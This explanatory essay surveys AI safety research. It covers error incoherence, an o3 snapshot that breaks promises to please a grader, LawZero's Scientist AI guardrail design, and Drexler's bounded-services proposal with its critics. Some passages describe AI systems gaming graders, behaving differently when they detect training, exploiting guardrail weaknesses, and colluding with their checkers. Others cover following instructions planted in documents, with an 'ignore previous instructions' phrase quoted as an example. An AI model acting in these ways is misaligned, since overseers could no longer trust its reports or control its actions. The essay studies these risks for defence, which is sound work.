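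The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family at least 30 times on each question. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software bugs and AI safety. Errors were less coherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again less coherent, with similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than small ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were at least as incoherent as the small models' errors, though that trend was noisy.

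Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion calls for some caution because their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 15, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 60%. Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. When they averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. They reply that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again, which is true of sending an email but not of editing a draft.

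More importantly, these tasks had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had rewarded the models for more or less the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that bias would dominate as models improve. The o3 run looks like a case of this. The model broke its promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under the other, so its failures were quite coherent. Both findings can be true if models fail erratically on hard tasks that developers score accurately, but fail consistently on tasks that developers score inaccurately.

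### Training signal or architecture?

The early and late snapshots of o3 differed only in their training, so the network's design can't explain why the later snapshot followed the grader so much more closely. The loop makes a system more agentic without changing the network or its training.

Architecture still limits what training can produce. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system which stores a separate answer for every input can never be an optimiser, and that a network can more easily become one if it can save and recall intermediate results. A language model has this kind of memory when it writes out its reasoning or runs in a loop with a record of its past actions. But the o3 snapshots responded very differently to the grader despite having the same architecture, so a developer who wants to avoid hidden goals should focus first on what training rewards.

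Comparing a purely pretrained model with the same model after reinforcement learning would be more direct, since even the early o3 snapshot had already had some reinforcement learning. Such comparisons exist for ability. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model at various points in its pretraining, and found that the model generally ended up better at mathematics when it had been better to begin with. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning gives a pretrained model new abilities only if pretraining barely covered the task and the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agentic AI, likewise describes reinforcement learning as refining a pretrained model rather than learning from scratch.

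None of this measures goals, but it suggests why goals might strengthen quickly. A pretrained model can already imitate people who plan, compete and tell examiners what they want to hear, and reinforcement learning may only have to make it do so reliably in pursuit of a reward. If so, a pretrained model is less of an agent than the same model after training on outcomes, but it is already close to being one, and a developer could make it one with far less training than pretraining took.

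Giving a pretrained model the o3 test would help settle this, though the result would be hard to interpret. A base model continues text, so documents about a grader who likes finished tasks might lead it to write about finishing tasks whether or not it was seeking approval. Højmark and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the early o3 snapshot. It broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both contained so much about honesty.

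## Scientist AI, a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

Scientist AI is a proposal for an advanced predictor. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described it as a world model that generates theories to explain data, joined to an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It would not learn by imitating people or by earning rewards for the results of its answers. In 2026, an overlapping group led by Bengio at the nonprofit LawZero published a more detailed design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, along with a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

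In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares the ideal Scientist AI to a very good simulator of the laws of physics, which would predict what happens to people without preferring any outcome. He and his co-authors hope scientists will use such a system to find and test hypotheses, companies will use it as a guardrail on AI agents, and researchers will eventually use it to build superintelligent systems more safely.

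### Recording who said what

A language model trained on a web page by the Flat Earth Society learns to continue the page as the society would. Scientist AI instead trains on a version that software has rewritten as a record that the society's website made a certain claim in 2025. That record is true even if the claim is false. The software would likewise turn "Hello!" into a record that a particular person said "Hello!"

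Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting *contextualisation*. The software marks most text, including claims in scientific papers, as somebody's claim, with its source and date. It marks only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as fact. Users can use the same factual wording to ask about something nobody has verified, such as whether a drug works. The podcaster Robert Wiblin describes the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

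Suppose a drug has a 20% chance of working before anyone comments on it. Its manufacturer would claim that it works with probability 0.99 if it does and 0.60 if it doesn't. Once the manufacturer makes the claim, the probability that the drug works is

0.2 × 0.99 / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.60) ≈ 0.29.

A model imitating the manufacturer would write that the drug works. A hospital with nothing to gain would report that the drug works with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the hospital then reports that the drug works, the probability that it does rises to about 0.79.

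Contextualisation could also protect the system from some attacks. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system receives them as a record of what somebody wrote, not as an instruction. A false claim planted in the training data is only evidence that somebody made it. But an attacker who could get false claims marked as facts would do much more damage. The safety case leaves attacks on the contextualising software for later work, and no complete version of that software exists yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must do but give no algorithm.

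### The Predictor and the Explainer

The main component is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a question and some context and returns a probability. Its training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability somebody would reach by starting with a broad prior that favours simpler explanations and updating it correctly on all the data. In symbols, the prior is P<sub>0</sub>, the data are D<sub>n</sub>, and the target is

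P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>),

where y is the statement in question and x is the context. The Predictor's own answer, Q(y | x), approximates this number. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend on the evidence and not on their effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong.

Most facts that people care about never appear in the data as facts. The design therefore includes a second network, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might explain a record or help answer a question. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. If the record is that somebody claimed X, the Explainer must propose "X is true" as one explanation, perhaps alongside "the author sells X". The Predictor must then estimate the probability of X even if nobody has measured X.

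The Explainer also helps when people use the system. Suppose someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, and the Explainer proposes a proof sketch. The Predictor gives the sketch a 70% chance of being sound, and gives the conjecture a 30% chance of being true if the sketch is unsound. The conjecture's overall probability of being true is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79, and a mathematician can read the sketch to see where the number came from.

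LawZero can't save effort by starting with an existing language model, because the design requires the Predictor to train only on contextualised data. Bengio and colleagues argue, but have not tested, that the Predictor should still be able to match such models, since contextualisation adds information to the text without removing any.

### The guardrail and its threshold

The scaffold controls which answers the system releases. It first uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer, and the probability if it gives no answer. The scaffold converts each probability p to *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. It can apply the same test to an action that an AI agent proposes.

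Suppose α is 0.5. The scaffold withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, because that adds 1.10 to the log-odds. It releases an answer that raises the probability only to 0.11%, which adds about 0.10.

Log-odds work reasonably well for comparing small risks, but they can mislead when the risk is already high. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 30% to 40% adds only 0.44 to the log-odds, so it passes, although it adds 50 times as much probability as the answer the scaffold blocked. Designers would probably want an absolute limit as well.

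Small risks can also accumulate. If 100 answers each add as much to the log-odds as the step from 0.1% to 0.11%, and these increases sum, the probability of harm rises from 0.1% to about 93%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A<sub>safe</sub>, on the extra log-odds of harm from the whole deployment. They assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within this limit. A running risk budget could enforce the limit, but they leave this to future work.

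The scheme also assumes that withholding output is safe. This is reasonable when someone asks how to make explosives, but not when a hospital relies on the system to warn it about failing equipment.

### Consequence invariance

A training process has *consequence invariance* if it never selects a Predictor for the real-world effects of its answers. This forbids several common methods:

- reinforcement learning that rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers;
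- training on people's approval, because approval is an effect of the answer on its reader;
- choosing between saved versions of the Predictor according to how accurate they were after release;
- rewarding the Predictor for effects that developers or the Predictor itself only expect.

Choosing versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release can favour self-fulfilling forecasts, as in the bank example. Bengio adds that it would also favour biased answers that persuaded engineers to give the Predictor more computing power.

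The rule also bars developers from rewarding the Predictor for answers with good effects, such as preventing accidents, so avoiding harm is left entirely to the guardrail. Developers can still train the Predictor to forecast the consequences of an action, including the release of its own answer. When several forecasts would each come true if released, the scaffold chooses between them by rules that people can audit.

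Developers can record what happens after release and add it to the data for a later training run. But the safety case also forbids letting those outcomes influence the selection of future Predictors. A company would find this hard to follow, because companies normally keep the products customers like and change the ones they don't.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition based on symmetry. For example, a marker might move one step left or right along a line, where publishing a forecast of the next step changes the odds of each direction. A Predictor could draw the marker towards +5 by forecasting "right" when it is below 5 and "left" when it is above. A mirror-image Predictor would draw it towards −5. If left and right are otherwise equivalent, a consequence-invariant training process can't favour either Predictor.

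A Predictor that draws the marker towards 0 is its own mirror image, so this symmetry doesn't rule it out. The protection therefore depends on how many relevant symmetries the real world has, which the safety case doesn't analyse. For instance, it isn't obvious what the mirror image of disabling a monitoring system would be. The formal property is also hard to verify by watching a Predictor's behaviour.

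### The safety bound

The ideal Predictor would give the exact posterior, but training only approaches this ideal. The central theorem limits the probability that an imperfect Predictor is dangerous, meaning that releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A<sub>safe</sub> over the whole deployment.

Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into *loss bands*, where all the Predictors in one band are about equally far from the posterior according to the training score. The theorem then uses two quantities:

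- R<sub>shell</sub> is the fraction of dangerous Predictors in the worst band, among networks with random starting weights;
- C<sub>bad</sub> is a limit on how many times more common dangerous Predictors can become within any band as a result of training.

At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

Suppose that one Predictor in a million is dangerous in the worst band, and that training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common. The probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor is then at most 1 in 10,000. The short proof multiplies the two quantities within each band and averages the results over the bands. The hard part is showing that the quantities are small, and neither can be computed directly in practice.

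The argument that R<sub>shell</sub> is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, a Predictor might have to declare a long series of unsafe actions safe to help a system escape human oversight. Bengio compares this to winning at Go. If only 1 move in 100 is good enough, and a player needs about 100 such moves, random play wins with probability 0.01<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>−200</sup>.

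The comparison also shows why the rarity of dangerous Predictors isn't enough for safety. Reinforcement learning rewards winning, and has produced programs that play Go extremely well, using strategies that random play would never find. Consequence invariance is meant to keep C<sub>bad</sub> small by ensuring that nothing in training rewards progress towards harm. Dangerous Predictors could then become more common only by accident, if some feature that training favours for other reasons happened to correlate with being dangerous.

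R<sub>shell</sub> is hard to estimate for the most accurate bands. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't learn much about these bands by generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones.

### Forty errors or one

Suppose a catastrophe requires the guardrail to miss 40 separate warning signs, and a random Predictor in the relevant band has an independent 0.1 chance of missing each. Then R<sub>shell</sub> = 0.1<sup>40</sup> = 10<sup>−40</sup>. Even if training makes dangerous Predictors ten billion times as common, the bound is

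10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>−40</sup> = 10<sup>−30</sup>.

Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme example of a guardrail supervising a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, the guardrail must misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If each misjudgement independently has a probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

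Now suppose that a single feature of the network causes all 40 errors, and that 1 random Predictor in 1,000 has it. The feature might be a tendency to trust any plan that comes with a professional-sounding explanation. R<sub>shell</sub> is now at least 0.001, and the same C<sub>bad</sub> gives a bound of 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup>. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound provides no protection. C<sub>bad</sub> would have to be below 1,000 for the bound to provide any.

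An appendix to the safety case addresses the same issue geometrically, by representing a Predictor's errors as an arrow. For example, the arrow might be able to point in 10,000 independent directions, 40 of which matter for the catastrophe. If it is equally likely to point anywhere, those 40 directions account for 0.4% of its squared length on average. If a Predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least 5%, the appendix's formula puts the fraction of dangerous Predictors below 10<sup>−176</sup>.

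Bengio and colleagues warn that this advantage can disappear if harmful errors line up with "flat" directions, along which a Predictor can change a great deal with little effect on its training score. They assume that this doesn't happen, but that is hard to accept without evidence. Neural networks generalise by using the same features to answer many different questions, so their errors are likely to share causes.

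Their best defence is that training would penalise a bad shared feature. The design requires a minimum share of the training to be on questions about harm, so a Predictor that generally underestimated danger would score badly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise emphasises that training directly penalises the errors that serious harm would require. For a narrow feature, however, the penalty could be tiny. If harm questions make up 1% of training, and the 40 crucial ones are among a million equally weighted harm questions, those 40 carry 0.01 × 40 / 1,000,000 of the total weight, or 4 parts in 10 million.

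### Hidden optimisers and hidden knowledge

The Predictor might develop an inner optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, with a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues don't claim this is impossible, but they argue that a dangerous pattern of errors is equally rare whether it comes from an inner optimiser or from ordinary mistakes. They add that the Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes long schemes harder.

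This reply depends on an accurate estimate of R<sub>shell</sub>. An inner optimiser is also the clearest example of a shared feature, since one goal could produce and coordinate all 40 errors. It would not need memory to keep that goal, because the goal would be in the weights. Training with consequence invariance does not favour such a goal, which is a better argument against inner optimisers than multiplying the chances of separate errors.

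A related objection is that a model may contain information that doesn't appear in its output. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. The design addresses part of the problem by having the Explainer produce its reasons as written statements. The Predictor assigns each reason a probability, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities don't fit the conclusion. But the network may also represent things that it can't express as statements, and Bengio and colleagues concede that these could stay hidden.

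Bengio argues that a guardrail doesn't need a full solution. He treats the Predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. With enough data and computing power, its confident answers should be right, although it may still answer "unknown" when it has the relevant information. A cautious guardrail blocks anything it isn't confident is safe, so withheld knowledge makes it less useful but not less safe. Future harm is rarely certain, so the guardrail would evaluate the statement that the probability of harm is below some limit, which is either true or false given the data and the prior.

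The safety case counts failures to make precise the requirement that confident answers be right. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or a probability below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. If the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it is given in use, the share of failures falls towards zero as training continues.

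A guarantee that holds for typical questions is weaker when an agent can choose the questions. Suppose the guardrail wrongly judges one proposed action in a million to be safe. An agent that can try ten million variations will find about ten that get past it. Bengio acknowledges that developers will also have to design agents that don't exploit the guardrail's weaknesses, and the safety case excludes hostile queries. This exclusion is significant because the guardrail would first be used to check agents that people don't trust.

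### Posteriors that nobody can compute

No computer can calculate the exact posterior over every statement expressible in words. Bengio and colleagues answer that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit, as data and computing power increase, so the guardrail should leave a margin for error. If its estimates could be off by 0.01 and the acceptable risk is 0.05, it should approve only actions with an estimated risk below 0.04. They also argue that a poor approximation doesn't give the Predictor a motive to steer the world, since training still doesn't reward it for doing so.

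That seems right about motive, but setting the margin requires knowing how large the errors are. The safety case leaves this to future work too. The errors are likely to be largest in unfamiliar situations, where people most need the guardrail.

The safety case also includes a simpler result for readers who doubt that C<sub>bad</sub> is small. As computing power grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as one using the posterior itself. This is close to the 2025 proposal's claim that Scientist AI, unlike current AI systems, becomes safer with more computing power. However, the simpler result doesn't specify how much computing power is enough, and it still assumes that the posterior reflects the relevant dangers.

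### Facts that nobody has observed

Nearly all the training records outside mathematics and the measured parts of science are claims, so the Predictor might learn the wrong meaning for factual questions about other subjects. If asked whether a new AI system is safe, it might estimate whether experts would call it safe. That interpretation could explain most of the existing records equally well.

Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact often explains thousands of claims more simply than a separate explanation for each. For example, "This drug lowers blood pressure" explains what doctors, patients and journals write in many languages, and it must also match the readings from blood-pressure monitors. A Predictor that gave the sentence another meaning would have trouble fitting both the claims and the readings.

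The reply works well for blood pressure, because people's claims about it are tied to measurements, but less well for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. There, the Predictor is supposed to treat doubt about the meaning of a question as doubt about the answer, which would make the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues present this as a premise to test. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he picked this one, saying he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of these statements would drift.

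Researchers could look for drift by asking pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or somebody's claim about it. They could also translate or rephrase a question and check that the answer stays the same.

### Can a system learn causes without acting?

Some outside critics argue that Scientist AI cannot learn how the world works from a fixed set of data. For example, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often than others, but only an experiment, or prior knowledge of causes, can show that taking away their lighters wouldn't lower their risk. The critics conclude that a system that can't act will always be worse at science than one that can.

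The first part of this objection is too strong, because Scientist AI's data would include the results of past experiments and its training would include questions about what happens when somebody intervenes. Its defenders add that causes generally come before their effects and that people's descriptions of causes are usually right.

It is harder to use existing records to choose the next experiment. Bengio and colleagues claim that probabilistic predictions can also be used to design experiments, without a reinforcement learning agent. People or the scaffold would then carry them out. The 2026 design lets the scaffold search databases and run simulations, as long as this improves the answer to the current question and never trains the Predictor to steer the world. The arrangement is coherent, but it may be slower than letting an agent experiment freely, which could make such a system less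 competitive.

The worry that a planner will recommend building an agent doesn't apply to the Predictor alone, because it returns a probability and not a plan. But a useful research system also needs a component that comes up with plans, and that component could recommend building an agent.

### What the safety case leaves out

The safety case covers only harm that comes from a misaligned Predictor. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude:

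- misuse by people who deploy an honest Predictor for harmful ends;
- agents that developers build on top of the Predictor;
- honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computing power;
- dangers that the posterior itself fails to recognise;
- a prior or dataset that somebody has engineered to produce harmful answers;
- hostile queries;
- interactions among several Predictors.

People also have to define the harm that the guardrail should prevent. Bengio and colleagues call this important and very difficult, and note that a definition that withstood heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They expect an imperfect definition to be good enough, because only the guardrail uses it and training never rewards the Predictor for satisfying it. An agent working under the guardrail might still look for harms that the definition misses.

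The exclusion of agents matters most for LawZero's own plans. LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions of Scientist AI, and a guardrail on somebody else's agent is already part of an agentic system. The safety of such a system depends on the agent, the scaffold and the definition of harm, as well as on the Predictor.

### Experiments so far

LawZero has not published a test of a trained Scientist AI Predictor. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page described one experiment, which used ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families with 8 to 32 billion weights. While a model processed a passage, the researchers disturbed its internal activity at one sentence, either by switching off some of the signals, as the training technique dropout does, or by adding random noise. They then asked the model to identify the sentence.

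All the models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish dropout from noise. Qwen3-32B could partly do so without examples, and became more accurate as the disturbance grew stronger. Since developers use dropout in training, the researchers discuss whether a model might be able to tell that it is being trained. If so, it could behave differently during training and afterwards, which would make tests of any AI system less reliable. The experiment doesn't test contextualisation, the Explainer or the safety bound.

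More tests may follow, since the project now has much more money. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars, partly for computing infrastructure. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Testing the guardrail could show how well it estimates ordinary harms, but would reveal much less about R<sub>shell</sub> and C<sub>bad</sub>, which concern Predictors that training could have produced but didn't.

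Bengio and colleagues suggest a more direct test. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them into narrow bands of loss, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R<sub>shell</sub> is small. Researchers could also check whether anything that affects training, such as the size of the adjustments to a network's weights, predicts which Predictors are dangerous. If something does, C<sub>bad</sub> might be large. A preliminary experiment that needs fewer resources would take an existing language model, train it further on contextualised data, and compare its honesty with that of the original.

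Such tests can refute the safety case more easily than they can confirm it. If researchers could be sure of recognising a dangerous Predictor and found none in 1,000 independent training runs, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a run producing one is below about 0.3%. No feasible number of runs could confirm a figure like 10<sup>−30</sup>. To be confident in a number that small, researchers would have to know how errors inside a trained network depend on one another.

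## Systems limited to bounded tasks

LawZero wants Scientist AI to have no preferences about outcomes. Another approach allows systems to pursue goals, as long as each goal is small. A system that has to translate a contract in the next minute would gain little from acquiring money or allies, or from staying in operation afterwards.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, built a picture of advanced AI on this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He calls such systems "services", and a collection of them that covers every task "Comprehensive AI Services". Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, wrote a summary with the same title (2019). Shah defines a service as a system that produces a limited result for a particular task, using limited time and resources.

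A task can have limits of four kinds:

- subject, meaning which questions or materials the system deals with;
- time, meaning when the system has to finish and how long its results count;
- resources, such as computing power, money and data;
- effects, meaning what the system may change outside the task.

The task "Translate this contract into French within a minute, on one computer, and return only the text" has all four limits. "Keep this warehouse at 5 degrees" limits the subject but not the time, and "make our company the market leader" has almost no limits.

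### Narrow systems and narrow jobs

A narrow system contains little information outside one field. A program that only plays Go can't write a threatening letter, even if told to. A general system with a narrow job may contain information about almost everything, but its developers or users give it only one task.

Drexler's favourite example is a superhuman translator, a general system with a narrow job. It would benefit from knowing history, psychology and chemistry, because books refer to all of them, but it would still only turn one text into another. Drexler cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, under which even a superintelligence could have translating the next page as its only goal.

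A narrow AI system stays narrow if someone steals it, whereas someone who steals a general system used only for translation can give it other tasks. A narrow system can still be dangerous within its field, as when someone uses a drug-design program to look for poisons.

Drexler expects training to narrow systems anyway. He argues that developers who optimise a system hard for one task, and penalise it for the resources it uses, will remove abilities the task doesn't need. Suppose they score a translator by its quality minus a penalty for computing. A version with quality 90 and a penalty of 10 scores 80. A module for planning car journeys would add 4 to the penalty and nothing to the quality, so the score would drop to 76 and training would remove the module. Knowledge of chemistry might add 2 to the penalty and 6 to the quality, so the score would rise to 84 and training would keep it.

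The pressure Drexler describes does remove useless abilities, but general reasoning improves performance on a great many tasks, and the ability to plan is often useful.

### The case for services

Drexler's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of many separate technical tasks.
2. As AI improves, developers can automate these tasks one at a time, including the task of building new services.
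3. A collection of services that can build whatever service is missing can eventually do anything a general agent could do.
4. No member of the collection needs an open-ended goal.
5. Nobody therefore needs to build a single goal-directed superintelligence.

Bounded AI services can speed up AI development without any system rewriting itself. One service might search for better network designs, another might test them, and engineers might use the results to build the next generation of both. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) pointed to automated systems that already outperformed people at assembling neural networks from standard parts.

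Drexler counts some agents as services, such as self-driving cars, which plan and act in the world. He thinks somebody will probably build a general agent with open-ended goals unless others prevent it, but he hopes that highly capable services will exist first and help to contain it.

### Designing a drug

An earlier paper by Nate Soares, a researcher at the successor to the Singularity Institute, worried that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody would sensibly treat medical research as one task. It might look more like this:

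| Step | Task for a service | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Target | List proteins that may drive the disease, with the evidence for each | Which disease to fund and which protein to pursue |
| Design | Propose 200 molecules that should bind to the protein, using 48 hours of computing | Nothing |
| Criticism | Predict how each molecule could do harm | Which 20 molecules to make |
| Laboratory | Make the 20 and test them on cells | Whether to go on to animals |
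| Trial plan | Draft doses, patient numbers and rules for stopping | Whether to approve the trial, and whether to take part |
| Monitoring | Flag unusual side effects | Whether to stop the trial or license the drug |

Drexler singles out spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment of patients as needing strong human oversight, which the law usually already requires. A single agent rewarded for curing the disease could gain by misleading the ethics committee, but the design service could not, because its task ends when it delivers its molecules.

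The division also allows services to check one another. Suppose 5% of the proposed molecules have a hidden danger, and two critics each miss a tenth of the dangerous ones. If they miss them independently, 0.05% of all the molecules are dangerous and get past both critics (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005). If the critics always miss the same ones, 0.5% do. Drexler therefore considers diversity among the systems essential.

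### Would one integrated system do better?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that complex work divides neatly among separate services. While writing his critique, he had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. He grants that an advanced AI might have modules, but he objects to requiring that people be able to specify or even understand their roles, because networks that learn their own internal divisions already tend to do better. Without that requirement, he adds, one could call each lobe of the brain a service.

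Ngo points out that even when work can be divided into separate tasks, people use mostly the same mental faculties for everything they do. If a hundred services all need common sense, it may take less effort to build it once. Shah draws a similar lesson from the history of deep learning, in which systems trained on a whole task have repeatedly overtaken systems that people assembled from parts. He expected services to arrive first and a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

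Scott Alexander raises three related doubts in *Book Review* (2019). The first is that some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from and so seem to require general common sense. Drexler answers that a system with such knowledge could still provide a service. Alexander also wonders whether agents might be easier to train than services, for example by letting AIs compete in simulated worlds. Finally, he asks whether thinking well requires some agency, since people constantly choose what to read and whom to consult.

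Drexler replied to Shah by email that integrated agents seem simpler only because the idea hides their machinery in an opaque box. An agent that designs drugs still has to do everything in the table internally. That is true, but it doesn't show that people can divide the work better than training can.

After this exchange, Shah pointed out that an opaque, integrated system could still work only on bounded tasks, without searching for long-term plans. The debate had conflated integration with long-term planning. Shah and Drexler disagreed about whether integrated systems would outcompete modular ones, but perhaps not about how dangerous the most competitive systems would be. If so, the critics can be right that integrated systems perform better without having shown that the best systems will seek power. Their argument does undermine the safety benefits that depend on separate parts, such as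 being able to inspect what one part sends to another.

### When the collection acts as an agent

Drexler argues that a collection of agents need not amount to one big agent. Suppose one service ranks three plans in the order ABC, a second BCA and a third CAB. If they vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The group's preferences are inconsistent even though each service's are consistent, so the group isn't maximising anything. Users can also set the services against each other by asking one to criticise another's proposal.

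But this depends on how the members are combined. If a coordinating service scores all three plans by expected profit and picks the highest-scoring one, the group becomes perfectly consistent. Ngo worries about this coordinator. It would need broad knowledge of the world to combine services for unfamiliar tasks, and it might need to plan over long periods to supervise large projects. It could then use all the narrow services to pursue a goal of its own. Ngo expects Drexler to answer that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services, which again raises the question of whether the work divides well.

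Limiting each service doesn't automatically limit the collection. If every service has to finish within an hour but can call another before it stops, the collection can run for years. If each of 500 services is allowed to spend $1,000, together they can spend $500,000. Somebody has to set limits for the collection as well, and the person who bought one service may have no power to do so.

Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agents also applies to systems with many parts. A shop might have separate services for prices, stock and advertising, all of which developers adjust every night to increase profit. If customers start to respond differently to advertising, the whole system will behave differently after it is adjusted. The system therefore counts as an agent under the test, even if the pricing service only fits a curve.

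Drexler accepts that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that linked services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He expects people to keep making the important decisions, because strategic decisions are slow enough to leave them time to choose, and a system able to make an excellent decision could offer several excellent options instead. Ngo replies that a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice only slows the firm down. A firm that removed the executive could end up with a system whose goal is to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. How far firms will go in handing executive decisions to AI depends largely on competition.

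### Building an agent out of services

A set of services that can do any task can also build a dangerous agent. Drexler acknowledges this, but his plan for defence relies on a period when people have superhuman services and nobody yet has a superhuman agent. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asks why there would be such a period. Someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet.

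Shah doubts that Drexler would call the combined system the kind of agent he had in mind. Nobody has trained the system as a whole towards one long-term goal, its aim depends on what the user types, and people can read the plan as it passes between the two parts. These are advantages for a careful user, but Dai is considering a careless user who removes the parts meant for human readers to save time.

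Dai also asks why a limit on a planning service would make its plans safe. The service might finish within the hour and return a plan that cures cancer by killing everyone. Shah answers that any pursuit of power would then be in the plan and not in the service, which he feels is easier to deal with, though he admits he can't really say why. Another commenter suggests that Drexler would reject "cure cancer" as too broad a task and have people divide it up first. This fits Drexler's drug example, but the arrangement's safety then depends on people choosing tasks well. A planning service with no such restriction has the same problems as Karnofsky's tool.

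### General models in narrow roles

In 2023, Drexler reviewed his forecast in light of language models. He thought that his general picture had held up well, but conceded that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He granted that this weakened his claim that general agents would be much more complex to build. He also granted that people would probably build such agents, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable group of agents with focused tasks.

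Drexler's forecast has been more accurate about scaffolds than about models. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes how a group of agents might write a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to search for news and company filings, another to extract the figures, and a third to run code that analyses the trends. The coordinating agent then writes up the results. This is close to what Drexler described, but developers can now fill all four roles with copies of one general model, giving each copy different instructions and tools.

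Shah and Ngo were closer to the truth on this point, since common sense did turn out to be worth building once and using everywhere. But dividing work among components has remained useful even though the components are general. Tomašev and colleagues expect cheaper specialised models to remain in use because the best general model costs too much for most jobs.

The change means that the scaffold, rather than the weights, limits what each agent can do. The agent that extracts figures has a narrow job, but its weights don't confine it to that job. If a filing contains hidden instructions to email the firm's accounts to a stranger, the agent might follow them, but it can't if the scaffold gives it no access to email. Developers can therefore keep much of Drexler's protection by restricting each copy's permissions, though they can also remove those restrictions in moments.

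Independent checking is weakened more. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. But in the drug example, critics that are copies of one model are also more likely to miss the same dangers.

### Behaviour that no component shows alone

Tomašev and colleagues draw a more worrying conclusion from Drexler's picture. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents that hire one another. No developer would have built or tested it as a whole. It might emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator, and people might not notice. They suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

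They also expect harms, such as collusion, that nobody could predict from the members' individual properties. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, likewise argues that a group can break safety constraints even if every model in it is aligned. Its examples include agents agreeing too early, which hides a mistake, and errors spreading when one agent reuses another's work. Dense connections within a group speed up both coordination and the spread of errors.

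Some of these failures can happen even if no system has a hidden goal. If each step in a chain is right 98% of the time and nobody catches the errors, a chain of 5 steps is right about 90% of the time and a chain of 20 only about 67%. Engineers can deal with much of this by adding ordinary checks. Collusion is harder to deal with, because the agents doing the checking might take part.

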